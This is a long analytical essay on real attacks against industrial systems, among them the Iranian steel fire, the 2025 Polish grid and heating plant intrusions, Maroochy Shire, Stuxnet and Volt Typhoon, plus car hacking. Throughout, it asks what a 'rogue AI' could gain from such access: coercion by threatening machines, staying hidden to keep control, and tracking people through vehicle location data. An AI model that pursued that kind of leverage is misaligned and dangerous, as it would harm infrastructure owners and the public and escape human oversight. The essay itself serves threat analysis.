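If Ebrahimi was right, the plant lost only a few hours of production. But he had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and nobody independent seems to have checked his account. A local news channel, Jamaran, said the attack had failed because a power cut had already stopped the factory. That fits poorly with the video, because a plant without electricity is unlikely to have been casting steel. Jamaran may have been wrong, or the fire may have been at Mobarakeh after all.

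National statistics are little help in judging how much production the attack stopped. Financial Tribune's *Iran’s Crude Steel Output Rises by 3.4%* gives Iran's output in July 2022 as 2 million tonnes, up 34% on the previous July. That was still below the 2.3 million tonnes made in May 2022, before the attack. Khuzestan Steel made 4.2 million tonnes in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Iranian steel plants damaged by air strikes* (2026), or about 0.35 million a month, so the national figures would look much the same whether the plant had lost a single morning or the whole of July. Iran also rations electricity to steelmakers in summer, which could explain the fall from May even without the attack.

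The fire was probably real. Nariman Gharib, an Iranian opposition activist in Britain who investigates cyber-espionage, told Tidy that workers had filmed it from another angle, and that one company had announced it was suspending production and later denied it. In one of the other videos, staff shout for firefighters and describe damage to equipment. The hackers also seem likely to have caused the fire, since they had the footage and the company acknowledged a cyberattack on the same day. The extent of the damage is unknown. Later summaries add little. For example, *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, Kalinowski's entry in a NATO-affiliated centre's collection of cases, relies heavily on Tidy's article.

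Air strikes in March 2026 hit two of the companies hacked in 2022, and the strikes are far better documented than the hack. New Lines' *How Israeli Airstrikes Targeted Iran’s Steel Industry* used satellite images, verified video and 3D reconstruction to show disruption at both Khuzestan and Mobarakeh, including gas flares that went out in the following days. Argus Media reported that both companies had halted production and that repairs would probably take months. A fire on one indoor production line is much harder to detect in satellite images, but customers would have noticed if the hackers had stopped either steelworks for months.

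Tidy notes that confirmed physical damage from hacking is rare. Apart from Stuxnet, the virus that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, he finds possibly one earlier case, at a German steelworks. The German cyber authority reported "massive damage" there in 2014 but never published details.

### What the hackers needed to know

Predatory Sparrow said it had carried out the attacks "carefully to protect innocent individuals". The video partly supports this, because it shows the workers leaving before the steel spills.

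The group may have watched the cameras live to check that the area was clear. It might instead have worked out the shift pattern, or learned afterwards that the area happened to be clear and taken credit for it. Live viewing seems the most natural explanation, since the group clearly got into the camera system or its recordings at some point.

If the group did time the attack, it had to know where people were, which a controller doesn't usually record. It also had to know which command would make that particular machine spill its contents, and at what stage of the process, and it needed a connection that would still work at the chosen moment. Stopping the machine might not have caused a fire, because molten steel cools and sets when it stops moving. That would have been expensive for the owner but would have produced undramatic video.

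The group had probably learned a lot about its targets beforehand. It began publishing gigabytes of data, including confidential emails, that it said it had stolen from the companies. Itay Cohen, a researcher at the security company Check Point, told Tidy that the group's sophistication suggested a state ran or sponsored it. Many people suspected Israel. Its defence minister reportedly ordered an inquiry into leaks that had led Israeli journalists to hint at their country's involvement. Israel doesn't normally confirm such operations, and the Iranian companies denied serious harm, so neither side has much reason to publish an account of what broke.

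Despite their care, the hackers put staff at risk. They could choose when to start the fire but not how the staff would respond, and the staff went towards it with hoses. Water trapped under molten steel can turn to steam explosively and throw the metal about. Checking that a room is empty before an attack does not remove this risk, because people come back to fight the fire.

### Thirty substations in Poland

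The attack of 29 December 2025 was much wider and less precise, and it took place during snowstorms and cold weather. CERT Polska, the Polish national team that investigates cyberattacks, compared it to arson and counted at least 30 wind and solar farms among the targets, along with a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

At each wind or solar farm, the intruders attacked the substation that connects the farm to the grid. These substations are normally unstaffed, so the owners and grid operators manage them remotely. A small computer called a remote terminal unit sends the substation's readings to the grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The intruders got in through an internet-facing gateway that required only a username and password. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts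 and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to many sites.

| Equipment | Its normal job | What the intruders did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal units | Exchange readings and commands with the grid operator | Corrupted the built-in software or deleted the files | The units failed and the operator lost contact |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect faults and isolate the faulty part | Deleted essential files | The relays shut down and would not restart |
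| Converters that link older equipment to the network | Carry messages | Reset them, then changed their passwords and addresses | Nobody could reach them |
| Operator-screen computers, at some sites | Show the state of the substation | Ran malware that destroys data | Data on the computers was lost |

Nearly all of this relied on passwords set at the factory or during installation. Where an operator-screen computer had a different password, the intruders tried to guess it and failed, and the computer survived. Some of the remote terminal units could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had switched the feature on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because older versions of the feature had a flaw that let an intruder bypass the check.

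The destruction was at least partly automatic. The intruders' program attacked devices in order of network address and stopped attacking a section of the network if it failed on any device there. This is a quick way to attack 30 sites in a day, but it ignores what each device does.

Investigators disagreed at first about who was responsible for the Polish attack. Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers matched those of a different group. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

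### Why the electricity kept flowing

The attack didn't stop any of the wind and solar farms from generating power. A remote terminal unit doesn't run a wind turbine, because each turbine has its own controller, which adjusts the blades to suit the wind. In Aliquippa and Erris, by contrast, the hacked controllers ran the pumps, so the pumps stopped when the controllers did.

Most industrial devices that lose communication carry on in their last known state, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*. For example, if an intruder destroyed the remote terminal unit at a wind farm sending 30 megawatts to the grid, the turbines would keep turning. The main breaker, a large switch between the farm and the grid, would stay closed because it had received no command to open. The farm would still deliver its 30 megawatts, but the figure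 would no longer appear on the grid operator's screen.

The grid operator has still lost remote control of the farm. It can't order the farm to reduce its output if a power line becomes overloaded, and someone has to drive there to disconnect the farm if a repair crew needs it off. The two broken protection relays could have mattered more, because a relay cuts the power when there is a short circuit. Without one, the short circuit can damage a transformer unless backup protection works.

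To cut off a farm's output, the intruders would have had to open the breaker or stop the turbines. CERT Polska thinks their access created a risk of this. In The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos' researchers say it is unclear whether the intruders tried to send such commands or only wanted to disable communications. Destroying the remote terminal units first would have been a strange way to switch the farms off, because a working unit might have carried the command to the breaker.

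According to CERT Polska, even a successful command to all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of the country's power output. The figure is second-hand, and wind and solar farms rarely produce at full capacity, especially solar farms in December. The interconnected grid of continental Europe keeps enough reserve to absorb the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts.

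Polish politicians gave different accounts of the danger. A senior minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. The minister's figure is close to the number of people the large plant heats, so he may have been describing a local failure there, while Tusk was talking about the national grid.

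At that plant, the intruders attacked the office computers. There were signs of suspicious activity as early as March 2025, although CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same people were behind it. On 29 December the intruders launched data-destroying malware on more than 100 machines. The plant's security software had planted decoy files that set off an alarm when anything changed them, and it stopped the malware partway through. The intruders tried again that day with a slightly different version, which also failed.

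### The turbine that did stop

The intruders had more success at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. This became public only in August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The plant was undergoing maintenance at the time, and its owner first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information.

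The intruders reached the heating plant from one of the hacked wind farms. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile data network that a grid operator used to communicate with them. Any device on the network could contact any other. The intruders scanned the network from the wind farm and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password.

CERT Polska found that this controller had not been visible on the public internet, so it was one of the private-network devices that internet scans miss. It also found that the same network setup was common in Poland, and believes the setup is widespread elsewhere. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route.

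The intruders explored the plant's network from 18 to 25 December and connected to three of its main controllers on the last day. They returned at about 5:30 a.m. on the 29th, stopped controllers, and set a password to keep staff from restarting or reprogramming them. At about 7:00, the steam turbine and the plant's water purification system stopped. This attack stopped a turbine, unlike the attacks on the remote terminal units, because these controllers ran the machinery directly.

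Staff began the recovery at about 7:30. They reset the locked controllers to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the programs. The intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10, but customers did not lose heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the result as a short-term outage and credits the operators' quick response.

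Backups made a large difference. The German office building also had copies of its programs, but its devices, unlike the Polish controllers, had no reset that would remove the password. Resetting the Polish controllers also erased their records of the attack, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months.

### How long repairs take

A locked or stopped controller still works as hardware, but one with ruined built-in software may not start, so its owner can't simply load a backup. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that engineers had developed a way to repair the hacked remote terminal units, but that some were too badly damaged to restore on site. He couldn't say what those devices did.

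No public account seems to give the repair time for the wind and solar farms, but a few days to a few weeks is a reasonable guess. If five crews each repaired one substation a day, 30 substations would take six working days, assuming the owners had spare parts and saved copies of the settings. Owners who had to order parts could have waited weeks, because industrial suppliers don't always keep them in stock. Snow and the New Year holiday probably also slowed the work.

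This is far longer than the two hours Braham took to restart its water plant, but a ruined controller is still small and replaceable. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Nothing suggests that the Polish attackers damaged a transformer, turbine or generator, although two of the sites lost relays that help protect such equipment.

Heavier damage would have taken more preparation. Dragos thinks the attackers had the skill to do more but were in a hurry and took whatever opportunities their access gave them. It also thinks a more disruptive attack would have needed software written for each targeted site. Their methods of breaking a remote terminal unit, like those used in the American lock-outs, could be reused on other units of the same kind, but wrecking a particular turbine would have meant learning about that turbine's protections and defeating each one. Even at the smaller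 heating plant, after a week of exploring, the attackers failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they hadn't studied them properly.

The strongest reason to take the Iranian fire seriously, despite the poor evidence, is that whoever caused it seems to have understood one production line well enough to make an ordinary machine release molten steel. That knowledge would have been of limited use at a steelworks with a different layout. An AI that could read thousands of stolen manuals and drawings in an afternoon would have an advantage in learning how each plant works, but it would still need the right documents, and those don't always match what engineers have built.

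### Breaking a machine or keeping it

The attackers in Poland gave up much of their access in a single day. They had been changing settings on at least one substation computer since 8 December, and had spent a week inside the smaller heating plant. After the attack they destroyed the controller they had used to enter the plant, and the owner tried to reset it but failed. About half an hour later they reset the wind farm's mobile router and gave it an unreachable address. Finally they wiped the gateway they had first come in through. These steps hid their tracks but also left them no way back in.

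This trade was reasonable for a saboteur, but a rogue AI that wanted to use machines would lose by it, because a remote terminal unit that won't start can't pass on anyone's commands. The owner then replaces the unit and probably changes the passwords. Visible damage also alerts owners of equipment the intruder hasn't touched yet. CERT Polska published its first report within five weeks, and anyone with the same equipment could read in it which factory passwords to change.

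An intruder could try to avoid this choice by damaging some machines and keeping others in reserve. That would work best if the sites had different owners, suppliers and passwords, so that an investigation at one didn't lead to the next. The Polish sites were so alike that they shared the same fault, which made them vulnerable together but also let the owners look for it everywhere once they knew about it.

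A rogue AI might gain more by threatening to break a machine than by breaking it. Threatening a steelworks could get the AI money or cooperation while leaving the machine in working order. But to make the owner believe the threat, the AI has to reveal that it has access, and the owner can then disconnect the equipment. The threat works only if disconnecting is slow or worse for the owner than giving in. It would have had little force against the Polish wind farms, which kept generating power after they lost their connection to the grid operator.

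Destruction could also be useful if the AI only wanted to keep people busy or stop them from using a particular machine against it. Repairing thirty substations that had stopped communicating would occupy a lot of engineers. But an AI that attacked a power grid would have to be careful, since its own computers need electricity.

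## Access that lasted: Maroochy Shire, Natanz and Volt Typhoon

The intruders in Muleshoe, Bremanger and Braham lost access within hours. Others have kept it for weeks, months or years. In 2000 a former contractor in Australia spent weeks sending commands to a town's sewage pumps by radio. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was active in some form from about 2007 to 2010. A Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon spent most of 2023 inside a small Massachusetts utility without interfering with the power or water supply.

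### Sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire

Maroochy Shire, a rural tourist area north of Brisbane, had about 120,000 people and 142 sewage pumping stations. A controller at each station received commands from a central computer and sent it alarms, both by two-way radio. A firm called Hunter Watertech had just installed the system. Its site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement and asked the council for a job. The council turned him down in January.

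Pumps then began to stop when they should have been running, alarms did not arrive, and stations lost contact with the central computer. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, report that Boden drove around the area on at least 46 occasions with a laptop, a radio and a stolen controller, sending commands to the pumps. They date those trips from 28 February to 23 April, a span of eight weeks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the start of the interference in late January, which means it lasted nearly three months.

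Staff first blamed the installation, a reasonable guess with such a new system. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but settings at the stations kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself. The system kept no log, so nobody could see who had sent which command.

The firm then began recording the radio traffic. Its investigator, Mr Yager, traced the corrupting messages to pumping station 14, went there, and found it working properly with no sign of tampering. He concluded that someone had another controller that identified itself as 14, so he renumbered the real station as 3. From then on, any message from "14" had to be false. On 16 March he found the false station on the network and briefly blocked it. The intruder shut out Yager's computer for a short time and came back under a different number.

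Hunter Watertech now knew it had an intruder, but Boden carried on for another 38 days. The worst damage came on 26 March, when technicians were already driving from station to station to work the pumps by hand. They couldn't keep up, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. It ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The shire's sewers carried that much in about 33 minutes, but the spill killed marine life and turned a creek black.

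A water utility can usually end the hijacking of a controller by unplugging a modem. Maroochy couldn't do this because Boden was using the same radio network that the stations needed to talk to the central computer. Switching it off would have left staff to run all 142 stations by hand. The network also accepted any transmitter that gave a valid station number, and Boden chose another number when one was blocked, so the utility had to find him to stop the intrusion.

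On the evening of 23 April an intruder disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car at around 10 p.m. and found the radio, the laptop and the controller, which he had set to identify itself as station 4. Abrams and Weiss give two versions of the arrest. In their summary, an officer happened to pull him over for a traffic violation. In their more detailed account, he was already a suspect under surveillance. The second version is easier to believe, because the stop came an hour after an attack and he had the equipment in his car.

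A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. He had argued that system malfunctions or staff mistakes could explain some of the messages, and he could point to identical messages sent on the same day from three different addresses. Engineers testified that two of the addresses belonged to maintenance staff trying to repair the damage, and those repairs had made the record harder to interpret.

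The attacks ended with the arrest, but the number of faults didn't return to normal until October. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000.

Boden had two advantages that a remote intruder would lack. He probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff, and he could drive to within radio range of it. Driving there also allowed the police to pull him over and catch him. A rogue AI couldn't be caught that way, but it would need an accomplice or a hijacked transmitter in the area.

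### How Stuxnet hid at Natanz

Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, used thousands of centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. They were linked in groups of 164 called cascades. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old and fragile design. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) quotes officials who said that up to 10% of them failed in an ordinary year. Because the centrifuges broke so often, sabotage could easily pass for ordinary failure.

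*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that Stuxnet carried out two separate attacks on the centrifuges, though they are often described as one. The earlier attack manipulated gas pressure while replaying normal readings to the control room. The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed and didn't use the replay.

The pressure attack took over the controllers that protected the cascades when centrifuges failed. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and fed them in a loop to the screens and any automatic alarms, so the process appeared healthy. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't leave. It also distorted the calibration of the pressure sensors, which kept the relief valves shut. The rising pressure strained the spinning rotors.

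Someone submitted a sample of this version to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says the attack was apparently active by late that year. The attack closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

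The speed attack followed in 2009 and was much cruder. The centrifuges normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. The new version commanded 84,600 for 15 minutes, then let them run normally for about 27 days. Next it commanded a slowdown almost to a stop and a return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes and took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. After another 27 days the cycle started again.

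During each attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's ordinary program. That program also updated the speed reading in the controller's memory, so any screen would have kept showing the last normal figure. The speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right.

The two routines together ran for 65 minutes in roughly every 54 days, less than a tenth of one percent of the time. Even that risked detection, because, as Langner points out, staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

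He also argues that the attackers chose to do less damage than they could have. If they had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers stopped each run before the gas solidified, apparently so that rotors would wear out early and the engineers would blame themselves or their suppliers.

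Nearly three years passed between late 2007 and the summer of 2010, although nobody has shown that Stuxnet was active in the plant for all of that time. Its behaviour on ordinary computers exposed it. The 2009 version could copy itself between machines and spread to about 100,000 of them around the world. A small antivirus company in Belarus found it in 2010. That August, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers the attackers had used to monitor and adjust the campaign.

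Blocking the servers didn't stop the code already in the controllers, which ran by itself. The attackers couldn't have stopped it either, because they had built no way to switch it off. So Stuxnet gave them lasting control only in a limited sense. They could repeat an effect they had designed in advance for years, but they couldn't change it at short notice.

### What the sabotage achieved

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, from a peak of 8,692. At the normal failure rate it would have expected to lose up to 870 in a whole year, so Albright and colleagues reasonably found the number suspicious. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet checked for before attacking, and a batch of badly made centrifuges might also explain the losses. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that hostile software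 had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Stuxnet probably broke some of the thousand and may have broken nearly all of them.

Langner estimates that this set Iran back two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version may have helped Iran overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasons that Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities and could progress quietly while the rest of the world thought the programme was in trouble.

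The uranium figures support the sceptics. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who said Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. Output even rose between November 2009 and February 2010, around the time the centrifuges were disappearing.

The growing stockpile proves that Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but it doesn't rule out a delay, because nobody knows how fast the stockpile would have grown otherwise. Albright and colleagues found that in the months after February 2010 the plant used more uranium gas for each kilogram it enriched, a sign that something was still wrong. Even so, a two-year delay seems too long. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so it could replace a thousand without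 much trouble. A longer delay would have to come mainly from engineers losing time and confidence over breakages they couldn't explain, which is possible but hard to measure.

To achieve even this much, the attackers had to know the plant in detail, down to individual valves and sensors. If Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz, they knew things about its equipment that international inspectors did not. Their knowledge also went out of date, because Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade over the years. Such a change would have made the pressure attack useless.

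The attackers also needed somewhere to practise. Langner concludes that they must have tested the attacks on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so they got in through contractors, who unknowingly carried infected laptops and memory sticks into the plant.

An AI could do much of the studying of drawings and programs, and simulation might replace some of the testing. The drawings would still be hard to get, and a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it uses. Langner doubts that other saboteurs would need such resources, since power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment that an attacker can study elsewhere. He is probably right about attacks that only need to break equipment. Running the same hidden attack for years without a mistake is harder,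 and the attackers at Natanz apparently thought that was worth building a test plant for.

### Volt Typhoon in American utilities

US authorities say Volt Typhoon wants to be in position to disrupt American infrastructure and slow troop movements in a war, most likely over Taiwan. China denies any involvement. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's break-ins on Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021, but some may be older. A joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) says US agencies had seen signs of the group keeping footholds in some victims' systems "for at least five years", which goes back to early 2019.

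The best-documented utility is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two small towns in Massachusetts. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) says that the intruders had been inside since February 2023. Shortly before Thanksgiving, the FBI phoned the utility's general manager to say its network was compromised, which was how the utility found out. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the figure most people quote. 300 days is slightly high, since Thanksgiving was only 295 days after 1 February, but it may include the time it took to get the intruders out.

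The word "grid" in that headline also overstates the evidence. Dragos, which helped with the investigation, found the intruders moving between computers "close to the utility's OT" and collecting data about it. Its case study doesn't report that they commanded a breaker or a pump, or that they could have. The five-year footholds were likewise in office IT. Even 300 days in an office network doesn't show how much work an intruder has left before reaching the controllers.

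The group has since moved closer to the machinery. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos found the group interacting directly with devices connected to control networks during 2025 and stealing sensor and operational data. The group had also broken into software that utilities use to map their infrastructure, which would help it plan a precise attack. A second group appears to specialise in breaking in and then handing over the access.

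Volt Typhoon works unusually hard to hide its connections. It relied on a large network of hijacked routers until the FBI disrupted that network in early 2024. Since then it has relied on a method that researchers call Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, describes how the group links a few hijacked devices in a chain, works through them for about four hours on average, then cleans up and abandons the chain. It can build another in under two minutes. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, also lists US Energy Department facilities among the victims.

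Defenders cut off IOCONTROL, the malware on fuel terminals and routers, by redirecting a single domain name. They can't do that to Silent Train, because each chain no longer exists by the time investigators have identified it. But the group constantly has to find new devices to hijack, and it has used more than 27 kinds. People might tire of this work, but an AI would not, and AI agents already do this sort of repetitive technical job well.

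### How concealment affects duration

| Case | How long | What the owner noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire | Eight weeks to three months | Faults, at first blamed on the installation | Police arrested the intruder |
| Natanz | Up to three years | Probably more broken centrifuges than usual | An antivirus company found the malware on other computers |
| Littleton | About 300 days | No physical effect | The FBI warned the utility, which then removed the intruders |

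In all three cases, the owner had no reason to look for an intruder for a long time. The intruders' skill may also explain why their access lasted, since people who are good at hiding may also be good at keeping access. Lviv helps separate the two explanations, because the same intruders, with the same skill, were first quiet and then disruptive. They had apparently been in the heating utility's network for 280 days when they turned off the heat, and the utility restored most of it within about a day.

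The lock-out at the German office building fits the pattern less well. It was obvious at once and still lasted for weeks, but the intruders had wiped the devices and left, so nobody was using the building's controls in the meantime.

Maroochy is the more serious exception. From 16 March the engineers knew that someone was interfering, but the interference continued for more than five weeks, and Boden did his worst damage in that time. He no longer needed his commands to look like faults, because nobody knew where he was and the council couldn't switch off the radio. So an attacker can keep access by concealing the effects or by using a connection that the owner can't do without. Most exposed water controllers don't have such a connection, since the staff of a small utility can manage without a modem for a few weeks. The operator of a large gas network or railway might find it much harder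 to disconnect.

Avoiding physical effects doesn't guarantee lasting access either. Volt Typhoon caused none at Littleton, but the FBI still learned of the break-in and called Littleton, which was already installing equipment to monitor its control network. That equipment helped trace the intruders, but only after the call.

Hiding also limits what an intruder can do with a machine. Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges for about an hour every two months. No one has reported Volt Typhoon operating any machinery. Intruders who removed alarms from an American controller in 2026 similarly left the equipment running. A rogue AI with this kind of access could wait for the right moment or use the access to back up a threat, but the owner might notice any pump it ran for its own purposes.

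### Cases that nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from intrusions that someone eventually discovered. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), by a committee of water engineers, can cover only incidents that were malicious, documented and disclosed. It would miss a pump failure that staff wrongly blamed on a bad installation and never investigated further. The intrusion at the smaller heating plant in Poland nearly went unrecognized too, because the plant's owner at first thought a contractor had stopped the turbine by mistake.

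In some of the missing cases, the access probably lasted a long time. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told The Record that "we will never find" some of the sites Volt Typhoon has compromised. He thinks the largest electricity companies can detect the group but many water utilities will never be able to. Lee has a commercial interest in saying this because his company sells detection, but US officials without that interest have also called any count of the victims an underestimate.

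Sabotage can stay hidden even longer. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne gave the first public explanation of Fast16, malware used in 2005. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, reports that it was deployed against Iran and silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, which could lead to anything from bad research to wrecked equipment. It is still unclear whether Fast16 ever broke a machine.

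A made-up example shows how much this could distort the averages. Suppose that many intruders break in at the same time and that each has a 5% chance of being discovered in any month. They will last 20 months on average. After two years, 29% of them are still inside and undiscovered. Those found by then lasted only about 10 months on average, so an estimate based on the known cases would be about half the true figure. The error is larger when owners take longer to discover intruders.

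There is also a bias in the other direction. A utility that finds a quiet intruder in the first week, before anything has happened, has little reason to disclose it, and journalists have little reason to cover it. An intrusion that lasted 300 days is more likely to make the news, so quiet intrusions may look more durable than they are. Nobody knows how many short ones went unreported, and Littleton might be typical or might be one of the few that lasted long enough to be worth a case study.

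## Connected vehicles and robots

If hijacking could ever give an AI something like a body, it would probably be through machines that can move around. Every machine described so far stays where its owner installed it, so whoever controls a pump can only push water through the pipes attached to it. A car can drive to an address its owner never chose, and a robot with legs and hands might walk into a building and pick something up.

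Machines differ both in where they can work and in how many jobs they can do there.

| Machine | Where it can work | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Water pump | One place | Move water through fixed pipes |
| Factory robot arm | One place | Any job within reach that suits its tool |
| Robot vacuum | One floor of one home | Clean, and often film the room |
| Robotaxi | Any road its software can handle | Carry people and parcels |
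| Humanoid robot | Many places a person can walk | In principle, a wide range of manual jobs |

Unlike a pump, a humanoid robot can do new kinds of work with new software, within the limits of its hands, strength and battery.

In most of the best-known cases involving vehicles and robots, researchers attack a machine they own, or one whose user has agreed, and report the flaw. These demonstrations show that access was possible at the time, but not how long an intruder would have kept control of the machine, because nobody was trying to take it back.

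### The Jeep in the ditch

In July 2015 Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove a Jeep Cherokee while two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, sent it commands from ten miles away. According to ITS International (2015), they started with the air conditioning, the entertainment system and the windscreen wipers. Then they cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a halt. Later they disabled the brakes, and it slid into a ditch while Greenberg pumped the pedal.

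The attack could work from more than ten miles away, and Fortune (2015) quotes Greenberg as saying the laptop could be across the country. This remote access was new, because Valasek and Miller's earlier attacks on a Toyota and a Ford had needed a computer plugged into the car, as Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls* explains. Critics had dismissed such work for that reason, and in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to answer them by using an unmodified car.

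The researchers' control over the Jeep's movement was patchy. A summary by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists what they could do:

- They could disable the transmission until the driver stopped and restarted the car.
- At lower speeds they could kill the engine, slam on the brakes or disable them.
- They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

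So the researchers could have hurt someone, but they couldn't have driven the Jeep to a place they chose. A year later they found a way around the safety systems that had blocked sudden braking and steering above about 5 miles an hour. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, said its fixes since 2015 prevented the new attack from working remotely, which the researchers disputed.

After the first demonstration, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the flaw. The recall doesn't mean anyone had attacked them.

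### Cars unlocked from a website

Carmakers now run websites and apps that let owners and dealers unlock or locate a car remotely. A flaw in one of these can expose a whole brand's cars at once. Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes such a flaw, which he and other researchers found in June 2024. Using only a licence plate number, they could take over key functions in about 30 seconds on any Kia with the right hardware, even if its owner did not subscribe to the online service. They could also add themselves as a second user, invisible to the owner.

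Researchers used license plate numbers to gain control of some Kia models. They could locate a car and operate its locks and horn (Teague, *Researchers Gained Control of Some Kia Models Using License Plate Numbers*), and they could also start its engine (InsideEVs, *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*). The speed of the attack was more alarming than these functions. Kia fixed the flaw in about two months.

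In November 2024 Curry and a colleague found a similar weakness at Subaru. The weakness became public in 2025. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that it gave them access to all vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could lock, unlock, start, stop and locate a car, and retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres.

Neither flaw let the researchers control the steering or brakes. An attacker could start a Kia from another continent, but the car would stay parked unless an accomplice was there to drive it. Subaru's location records might be more useful to a rogue AI, since they would show where a person sleeps, works and worships, and who they visit.

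Miller and Valasek spent about a year on their attack and gained partial control over the movement of one family of vehicles. Curry's group gained much shallower control over far more cars, with much less work per car. No public demonstration seems to have let one person steer a whole brand's cars. A self-driving fleet would be easier to control this way, because its cars already steer themselves and take their destinations from a server.

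### Cars that would not start

In real incidents, intruders have mostly made cars unusable. The first large incident was in Austin, Texas, in 2010. A dealership, Texas Auto Center, had fitted cars with a box that could block the ignition if the buyer fell behind on payments. The box could also sound the horn to help repossession agents find a hidden car.

Customers began calling the dealership to say that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns kept honking. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that the dealership first suspected mechanical problems, just as staff at Maroochy Shire had first blamed the installation. Some owners missed work and paid for tow trucks, and some disconnected their batteries to silence the horn. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee, who they said had used a colleague's password.

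According to an account quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010), the intruder first looked up particular customers. He then found a list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and worked through it in alphabetical order, disabling just over 100 cars before the attack ended.

The dealership ended the problem by resetting its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Someone had been altering its business records since mid-February, and the intruder was arrested on 17 March, so he may have had access for up to a month. He had little control over the cars. Washington Examiner's *Disgruntled employee hacks Webtech Plus, remotely disables 100+ cars* notes that the system could not stop a vehicle while someone was driving it.

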